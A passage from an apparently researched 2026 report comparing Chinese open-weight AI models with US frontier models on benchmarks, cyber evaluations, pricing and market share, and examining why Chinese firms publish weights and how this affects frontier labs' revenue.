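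| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

K3 was closer to the frontier than the other models of 2026, but not as close as R1 had been. The figures are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the other models' scores are held fixed, K3's lag would be 7.1 months at the lower end and 2.8 months at the upper end.

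K3 did just as well on Artificial Analysis's index, where it came third in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But by November its successor was far behind the leader. In the table, the April scores come from Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and the June scores from yaroslavvb. K3's score of 57 comes from Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3* (2026), and its August score from SemiAnalysis's *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

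| Month in 2026 | Index version | Best Chinese open model | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Before 4.1 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 6 |
| June | 4.1 | GLM-5.2: 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 9 |
| July | 4.1 | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Fable 5: 60 (June score) | 3 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Kimi K3: 60 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 3 |
| November | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 18 |

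The rows come from different versions of the test. The June revision gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The August update improved the grading and, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted, raised scores slightly. Version 5, which changed more, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

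Thescoring method can change a model's score substantially. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists K3 at 44 points, down from 60 in August. Moonshot had not made the model worse, so the 16-point drop comes from a change in how it was measured. K3.1 Pro scores 47, three points more than K3.

That explains the lower Chinese scores but not necessarily the wider gap, since a harder test can lower everyone's score. To separate the two, one needs the score on version 5 of a model that led in the summer. Call Fable 5's score on the new version x. In July it was 3 points ahead of K3, and on the new version it would be x − 44 ahead. The revision would then account for x − 47 of the 15 points by which the gap grew, and newer models for the other 62 − x:

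- If Fable 5 scored 47, the revision would explain none of the widening.
- If it scored 55, the revision would explain 8 points and newer models 7.
- If it scored 62, the revision would explain all of it.

Even this relies on a point on the old version being equal to a point on the new one, which may not be true. The rise from 3 to 18 points is therefore no reason to think the lag grew sixfold.

Other autumn results suggest a lag somewhat longer than K3's 4.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in October on cybersecurity. Each test covers only one skill, and both predate the November scores.

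### Have Chinese models caught up?

K3's launch revived the claim that Chinese models had caught up. The evidence included 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The best Chinese open models match the newest American models on well-known benchmarks.
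2. These benchmarks are a good guide to how the models handle unfamiliar tasks.
3. The match extends to all the important skills, including cybersecurity and long tasks.
4. Chinese models cost less for work of the same quality.
5. Therefore, Chinese models offer frontier capability at a lower price.

#### Public and held-out tests

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support the statement about well-known mathematics and science benchmarks. V4 Pro's results are given for comparison, and all figures are percentages.

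| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

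PortBench is the only one of these that CAISI keeps private. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 behind on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Similarly, V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on those CAISI had chosen before seeing the results.

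One explanation is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, or that the test questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI considers tuning plausible, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. Difficulty also matters, because the mathematics tests are so easy for current models that they all score close to 100%, which hides any difference. On the hacking puzzles, which are public but hard, GLM-5.2 scored 31 points below GPT-5.5.

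Chinese models sometimes do well on private tests. On AA-Briefcase, a private set of realistic office tasks, K3 had an Elo score of 1,543, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. So benchmark tuning cannot explain all of K3's success. Still, a developer's own selection of benchmarks is a poor basis for estimating how far its model trails the frontier.

#### Cybersecurity and long tasks

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese models trailed further on a long cyber task than on short ones. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The long task was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as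 far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. In the simulation, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese models had narrowed the gap. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of long tasks. The step count also doesn't show whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

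K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well short of the frontier. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

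The difference was greater on ExploitBench, where a model is given a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and must build an attack from it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It suggests distillation as a possible cause of the gap. The most serious outcome is running arbitrary code on the target, which the leading American models did in 20 of 41 cases on average and K3 never did.

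These comparisons may overstate the gap for ordinary customers. The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions may refuse the same tasks. AISI also says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not adapt the tests to them.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came closer on some of these skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, it trailed those two. Epoch AI's broader cyber index later ranked it first among open models, but six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Chinese models may therefore match the frontier at finding flaws before they do at exploiting them.

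#### Price at equal quality

Price per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Evaluators therefore compare the cost of completing a task, and the result depends heavily on which American model they use for comparison.

AISI compared the cost of Chinese models with that of older American flagships of similar ability, on tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold difference. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so hosting a model elsewhere may cost more or less.

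CAISI instead compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model of similar capability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A buyer who needs only that level of capability can therefore find an American model at a comparable price. The 45-fold saving applies only to buyers who would otherwise have paid for Opus 4.5.

The saving is smaller still at the top of the range. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task on its index at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and V4 Pro $0.04. On AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

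## Why Chinese companies publish their weights

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. Once a company publishes the weights, its competitors can sell access to the same model. Analysts have suggested that openness helps Chinese companies win trust abroad, sell cloud computing, attract engineers and outside help, or create demand for Chinese chips. Others think companies do it because the government wants them to. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a reason that applies to a cloud company may not apply to a start-up.

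### Trust and reach

Z.ai's flagship model was still closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, has said that the leadership changed its mind after DeepSeek's release of R1 showed that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Li also said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". Published weights let American customers use the model without that API.

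Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took a similar view in March 2024, before the company had published anything important. He said that giving away a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that companies that had fallen behind were the ones likely to do it. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial reason in 2024. He argued that the advantages of closed models are temporary, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said it earns a company respect. DeepSeek is funded by a hedge fund, which makes it easier for the company to take this view.

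If a closed Chinese model sold well abroad, that would be evidence against the idea that Chinese companies publish their weights to gain foreign customers' trust. Alibaba's newest flagship model, which customers cannot download, will be a good test.

### Cloud computing and hosted access

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says that open models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. A start-up might build a product on a free Qwen model and then rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who use free Qwen models, but AI revenue also comes from customers who pay for closed ones.

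Alibaba uses its free models to advertise its paid services. On the download page for Qwen3.8, Alibaba's Qwen team recommends using the model through an API and points readers to Alibaba's own API. But a cloud company can also make money from models it did not build. Tencent's marketplace sells access to DeepSeek and GLM models as well as Tencent's own, according to OhmyNews. Cloud revenue therefore explains why Alibaba and Tencent want good open models to exist, but does not fully explain why they pay to train them.

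Publishing weights works less well for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no large cloud business. They can sell access to their own models, but other hosts can undercut them. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* reports Epoch AI's figures for OpenRouter on 16 September 2026. Eight providers offered Z.ai's GLM-5, some of them below Z.ai's price, and outside providers handled 75% of its tokens over 24 hours. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was available elsewhere for 87% less than DeepSeek charged.

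These numbers give a rough idea of when closing a model would pay. Suppose every host charged the same price. Z.ai would earn money on 25% of GLM-5's traffic, so closing the model would raise its revenue if more than a quarter of the traffic stayed:

revenue if closed ÷ revenue if open = share of traffic that stays ÷ 0.25.

Revenue would double if half the users stayed and fall by 60% if a tenth did. The figures cover a single day on a platform where users can switch models easily, so Z.ai could lose many users. A licence that charges large hosts can collect some of this money without closing the model. Moonshot has used one since K3, Alibaba adopted a similar one for Qwen3.8-Max, and crypto.news reports that MiniMax changed its licence to restrict unapproved commercial use.

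### What the companies earn

Chinese AI companies still earn little compared with the US frontier labs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year in September 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax together earned about $11 billion from AI. ByteDance had the largest share, about $4 billion, although it keeps its main models closed. DeepSeek was on course for about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $6 billion for the other four.

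Alibaba probably accounts for much of that remainder. It expected annual recurring revenue from its model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the June quarter and reach 30 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) by the end of the year, as Liu reported on Alibaba's news site.

Openness cannot be the only reason for the low revenue, because ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, also earns far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Meinhardt and colleagues found several ways to build a business on open models but considered their long-term prospects uncertain.

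An admired open model can nevertheless help a start-up attract large investments before it brings in much revenue. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

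### Recruitment, chips and scarce computing power

Luong argues that popular open models also help new companies attract engineers, and gives Moonshot and MiniMax as examples. The evidence is mostly statements by founders and analysts. A comparison with hiring at ByteDance would be more convincing.

Another explanation is that open weights help Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's engineers, for example, can adapt their software to a published model without asking its developer. But DeepSeek could give Huawei the weights privately, so this explains the government's enthusiasm better than it explains a company's decision to publish them.

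Some analysts think Chinese companies publish their weights because they have too few chips to serve users themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this because Alibaba, which has the most computing power of any Chinese developer, also publishes the most models, while smaller companies with less computing power have often tried to sell closed access first. They also point to spare capacity at Chinese cloud providers. According to Luong, data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were running at 20% to 30% of capacity.

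This shows that a company can have other reasons to publish, but scarcity may still matter for start-ups. A half-empty data centre in Inner Mongolia may not have suitable chips for a model as large as Kimi K3, and even if it does, Moonshot would have to pay for them.

### The two feedback loops

Luong's paper argues that openness strengthens Chinese AI through two feedback loops. The first works through software:

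1. A company publishes a model, and developers around the world adopt it.
2. They adapt it, find better ways to use it and publish some of their results.
3. Chinese laboratories build on this work, and their next models attract more users.

In the second loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use small open models, which are cheap to adapt. Their machines generate data that isn't available on the internet, and engineers use it to improve the models. Better models make it worthwhile to automate more work, which produces more data. In one Guangdong factory, an inspection system using 5G cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

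Both loops require something to come back from the people who use the weights, but a downloaded model sends nothing back by itself. What the developer gains depends on how people use the model:

- If a factory fine-tunes a small Qwen model on pictures from its production line, the pictures and the improved weights stay with the factory. Alibaba gets nothing unless the factory shares them or buys a service.
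- If a start-up uploads its version of Qwen to Hugging Face, Alibaba can study it, but so can Moonshot and OpenAI.
- If a customer uses Qwen through Alibaba's API, Alibaba can see what the customer needs. It would see the same if the weights were closed.

The industrial loop is therefore more likely to improve the factory's own model than the next version of Qwen. Luong herself describes the factory data as proprietary. Chinese law also limits data sharing. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered".

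Yang of Moonshot said after K2's release that publishing the weights helps the company find customers but does not help it improve the base model. Yang gave the example of a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on top of K2.

The evidence for the software loop is stronger, mainly because Chinese laboratories use each other's work. ByteDance, for example, adapted a Qwen model into a video-captioning model that was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. The technology investor Kevin Xu argues that such sharing saves the laboratories from repeating expensive work. But a company can use its rivals' releases without publishing its own, so the loop better explains why Chinese AI as a whole gains from openness than why any one company publishes its weights.

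### What the state has done

The Chinese government has favoured open-source software for years. Its 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025 made open-source AI a priority. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have funded it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China reports, though he also warned about the advance of AI in the same speech.

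Much of the financial support is for AI in general. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and the central government subsidises customers' API fees. None of this support seems to depend on publishing weights, so companies with closed models can benefit too. The legal proposals that Cheung and Wang describe would subject powerful open models to extra checks rather than exempt them.

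The government has its own reasons to like open weights. A ministry, a bank or the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off access. Open models also help Chinese diplomacy in developing countries. But encouragement is different from direction, which would mean ordering companies to publish or penalising those that refuse. Most of the evidence points to encouragement:

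- Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party or the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough.
- Z.ai's leadership changed course because of a competitor's success, by Li's account, and not because of a government plan.
- ByteDance has kept its main models closed and is still the highest earner of the six companies.

Luong connects state support to the growth in Chinese open models, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. American open models grew from 213 to 622 in the same period. But open Chinese models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before the AI+ initiative. ChatGPT's success and the release of Llama probably also led more companies to publish models. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support played a substantial role but was not the only cause, and that this support may not continue.

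The government has come closest to directing companies on openness when seeking to limit it. In 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models, and the Ministry of Commerce then drafted export rules.

### Alibaba's open and closed flagships

Alibaba is the hardest company to explain, because it published the weights of one flagship in August 2026 and withheld those of the next in November. The table's sources are *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) for the earlier models, and *Alibaba、次世代AI「Qwen4-Max」をプレビュー公開* (Mynavi News, 2026) and *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) for the newest.

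| Date | Model | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | API only | Jordamøn |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | API only | Jordamøn |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | API, followed by the weights of a text-only version | Qwen |
| 11 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max-Preview | Subscription only | Mynavi News |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | API and Alibaba's apps, closed weights | Stan |

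The subscription requirement applied only to the preview, and Alibaba began selling the full model by the token five days later. Subscribers paid 39 to 312 yuan a month, and unused credits expired at the end of each month. Alibaba has promised open versions of smaller Qwen4 models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba had kept every model in its top "Max" line closed since the line began in January 2025. But on 3 August 2026, Alibaba (2026) promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week, and it did. Unlike the paid version, the downloadable model does not accept images or video. Companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue from hosting the model or building coding assistants on it need a separate licence.

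Alibaba may have released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August because of competition. While it kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai had taken turns leading the open models, and Moonshot had just published K3. The release put Alibaba back in second place among developers of open models.

The two main explanations for why Alibaba closed the next model are money and regulation. Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and Chinese media reported a dispute in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. The government had also proposed restricting exports of "world-leading" models in October. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* lists Qwen4-Max among several releases that developers made safer after that proposal.

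The commercial explanation fits the longer record better than the draft rules do. Alibaba was withholding its flagships a year before the draft came out, while Moonshot and Tencent published large models in November, after it came out. The draft may still have influenced Alibaba's decision. If the government dropped it and Alibaba still kept Qwen4-Max closed, that would be good evidence that revenue was the main reason.

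Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen4-Max, so no other host can sell the model for less. Alibaba still charges a quarter less for it than for Qwen3.8-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

### Will openness end at the frontier?

Yang's remark from 2024 suggests a general argument:

1. Companies publish weights because customers would otherwise choose a better-known model.
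2. A company that reaches the frontier no longer has this problem.
3. Publishing a frontier model would give its competitors a valuable product for free.
4. Chinese companies will therefore stop publishing their best models when they reach the frontier.

The second premise is doubtful. Li said that Americans don't accept Chinese APIs, and that reluctance has little to do with how capable the models are. A bank that refuses to send its documents to a company in Beijing will still refuse if the company's model is the best in the world, but it might run the model on its own servers.

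Companies don't necessarily wait until they reach the frontier to stop publishing their weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max even though its own charts show the model scoring 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, well behind both Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and the open Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Moonshot, by contrast, published K3 after it had beaten every rival on a web design leaderboard. But K3 trailed the best American models overall, so its release doesn't show what Moonshot would do if it had a clear lead.

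Investor pressure has had mixed effects so far. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, months after it listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax, which is also listed, tightened its licence. DeepSeek still used the MIT licence in October, when news of its $12 billion funding round came out, but its new investors have had little time to ask for changes.

The Chinese government may overrule companies that want to publish their weights. In August 2026 Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that China would begin to restrict its most capable open models in late 2028, after the industry had consolidated and foreign developers depended on Chinese cloud services. The Ministry of Commerce published its draft rules only two months after that prediction.

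## Effects on the frontier labs' prices, customers and strategy

A frontier lab decides who may sell its model and at what price, but anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five companies sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

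### How published weights lower prices

An open model can put pressure on a frontier lab in four steps:

1. A developer publishes the weights, and many hosts begin to sell access to the same model.
2. Customers choose between hosts mainly on price and speed. The price falls towards the cost of running the model, because the hosts did not pay to train it.
3. Customers whose work the open model can do have less reason to pay the lab's higher price.
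4. The lab can still charge a premium for work that the open model can't do, until a better open model catches up.

Kimi K2.6 is a good example of the second step. TokenMonopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* listed 22 hosts in June 2026. They charged between $204 and $315 a month for 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. Moonshot charged $263, and eleven hosts charged less.

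Nagle and Yue found that, weighted by use, open models on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens in summer 2025, while closed models cost $1.86. They attribute most of the difference to competition between hosts. However, the correlation between an open model's price and its number of hosts was only −0.23, and small size also makes some open models cheap.

Moonshot's newer licence weakens this competition. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement, and Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of their revenue. A host that pays 30% must charge at least 43% more than its running costs to break even (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). When the weights of Kimi K3 came out, seven providers already offered it on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, according to Willison (2026). Most customers will probably need a host, because few are likely to run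 such a large model themselves, according to analysts' comments that Outlook Business repeats from other reports.

K3's price may still have room to fall. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that the model costs $0.08 to $0.30 per million tokens to run, depending on the chip and speed, while its list prices are $3 for input and $15 for output. The real margin is smaller than the gap between these figures, because the estimate is for agent sessions, where much of the input is repeated and usually sold at a discount.

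The capability lag limits how long a lab can charge a premium for a new model before a free equivalent arrives:

earnings before a free equivalent arrives = monthly revenue after running costs × lag in months.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month after running costs. If an open model matches it after 4.4 months, the lag for K3, the lab will have earned $880 million, less than the cost of training. If the lag is eight months, the lab will have earned $1.6 billion.

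More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This fits the argument, but customers would move to newer Claude models even if open models didn't exist. Some customers also stay with a closed model after an open one has matched it, so the time limit isn't strict.

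### The cost of one workload

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month, each with 150,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and takes *f* of staff time to deal with when it fails, then

expected cost per completed task = (*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*) ÷ *p*.

The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI, Willison and TokenMonopoly. The success rates and the $5 of staff time per failure are invented for illustration. The formula assumes that staff notice every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

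| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 1,000 attempts | Assumed success rate | 1,000 completed tasks, tokens only | With $5 of staff time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2,400 | 90% | $2,667 | $3,222 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $600 | 70% | $857 | $3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $900 | 70% | $1,286 | $3,429 |
| Kimi K2.6, cheapest host | About $1.14 on average | $204 | 50% | $408 | $5,408 |

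K2.6 has by far the lowest token costs, but counting the staff time spent on its failures makes it by far the most expensive. At these success rates, K2.6 costs less than Fable 5.2 only if each failure takes less than about $2.50 of staff time. For K3, the limit is about $4.35. Failures by an agent that sorts customer complaints may stay below these limits, but a mistake that takes a programmer half an hour to find will exceed them.

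PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) also argues that, for agents, the failure rate matters more than the price per token. OpenAI sells its top model, GPT-6 Astra, partly on this basis, saying that it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. The table does not account for differences in token use, but at the same price per token, a model that uses twice as many tokens per attempt costs twice as much.

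The cheapest model that can do the work isn't always Chinese. GPT-6 Sol costs a third less than K3 here, and OpenAI's smallest GPT-6 model, Luna, would cost $30 for the 1,000 attempts. The premium a frontier lab can charge therefore also depends on what other American labs charge for their smaller models.

### Price cuts and lost customers

The frontier labs cut many prices in 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, Hürriyet Daily News reports. OpenAI released Sol and Luna on 22 September at half the price of the models they replaced, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

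Prices for the labs' best models held for longer. In September OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for theirs. Forkast interpreted this as an attempt to avoid a price war before the companies went public. Anthropic then cut its prices to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2.

Competition from cheaper open models would produce this pattern, but the American labs also compete with each other, and better chips and software make every model cheaper to run. The research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing the same text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. Nobody has worked out how much of that fall is due to Chinese models.

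The companies known to use Chinese models provide more direct evidence of competition. Reuters reported three examples in November, in an article about a proposal to make such companies disclose their use:

- Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it runs its few Chinese models through American providers.
- Anysphere, which SpaceX has since bought, built the Composer 2 model in its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi.
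- DoorDash sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. It uses an Anthropic model for the hardest work, according to Mint's *What to know about the Chinese AI models rattling US stocks*.

These cases affect the frontier labs differently. If Airbnb would otherwise have used a small GPT model, OpenAI loses a little API revenue, and the American company hosting the model earns money that Alibaba may never receive. Composer 2 could be more serious, because coding is one of Anthropic's main businesses and Cursor can offer customers its own model instead of reselling Claude. DoorDash still pays Anthropic, though probably less than if it used Claude for everything.

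### Shares of tokens and of spending

Two studies from late 2025 concluded that closed models kept most of the market despite their higher prices. The first, a draft dated 18 November 2025 by Nagle (MIT and the Linux Foundation) and Yue (Georgia Tech), uses OpenRouter data from May to September. Open models processed about 21% of the tokens but earned 4% of the revenue, which the researchers calculated from list prices. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million, while the leading open models together earned $142,000.

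In the main regressions, developers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. For example, Qwen 235B scored higher than GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but developers used GPT-4.1 far more.

Nagle and Yue then simulated what would happen if customers switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Spending fell by about 71% in the median case, which they extrapolated to savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That is probably too high an estimate of waste. OpenRouter had only about 1% of the market, and Chinese models often do worse on private tests than on the public benchmarks the simulation used. Customers may also pay more for reliability or to avoid using a Chinese model.

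A simulation in the same paper removed open models from the market. Total spending rose by only 1% to 3.5%, because small closed models could replace them cheaply. So in 2025 open models directly saved their users relatively little money, though the simulation leaves out any effect open models had on closed models' prices.

OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the second study, *State of AI*, in December 2025. It covered the year to November. Closed models from outside China averaged 70% of tokens, Chinese open models 13% and other open models 13.7%. *State of AI* described an "equilibrium" in which open models had roughly 30%. Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter's figures that even very large price differences shifted little demand.

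That equilibrium did not last. In one week of November 2026, Chinese models alone processed 53% of OpenRouter's tokens. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that their token volume rose sevenfold between March and August, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. By August, Tunguz (2026) had found signs that buyers did respond to price. Models below the state of the art processed 84% of OpenRouter's tokens, and the six most popular of them cost about 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5.

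Spending has changed much less than token use. The best evidence comes from Vercel, a developer platform that also routes requests to different models. In June, open models accounted for 29% of tokens on Vercel but less than 4% of spending (Vercel, 2026). Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending, so customers spent at least about 14 times as much per token on them as on open models.

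The open models' share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6%. Vercel attributes over 90% of the growth to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newer models cost more than earlier Chinese ones. Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are the first open models to compete noticeably with the frontier labs for spending. In August open models processed more than half of all tokens on the platform, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending. The frontier labs are therefore losing cheap work much faster than expensive work.

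### Revenue and switching costs

Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This growth came while Chinese open models were gaining users quickly, but it was down from 145% in the previous quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

There is not enough evidence to blame the slowdown on Chinese models. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks OpenAI had better models for practical use at the time. He also points to customers' dislike of several Opus versions and to Anthropic's rules on keeping Fable users' data. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". American or Chinese competitors could cause this.

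PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that switching costs protect Anthropic better than its lead on benchmarks does. Companies have built its coding tool, Claude Code, into their software testing and compliance systems, so replacing the model takes much more than changing one line of code. PitchBook put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and Anthropic's share of enterprise coding at 54%.

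The data from OpenRouter and Vercel are a poor test of this claim, because developers use these platforms partly to make switching easy. A bank with a long contract and an approved Claude installation may take years to switch. But a company that already uses Claude can send its simpler tasks to a cheaper model, as DoorDash does, without giving up Claude Code.

### American open-weight models

American companies have also responded by releasing open models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google publishes Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models. Both companies' open models compete with the cheaper Chinese ones, while their flagship models stay closed. OpenAI's open models processed 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, compared with 14.4 trillion for DeepSeek and 5.6 trillion for Qwen, though gpt-oss was available for less than four months of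 that year.

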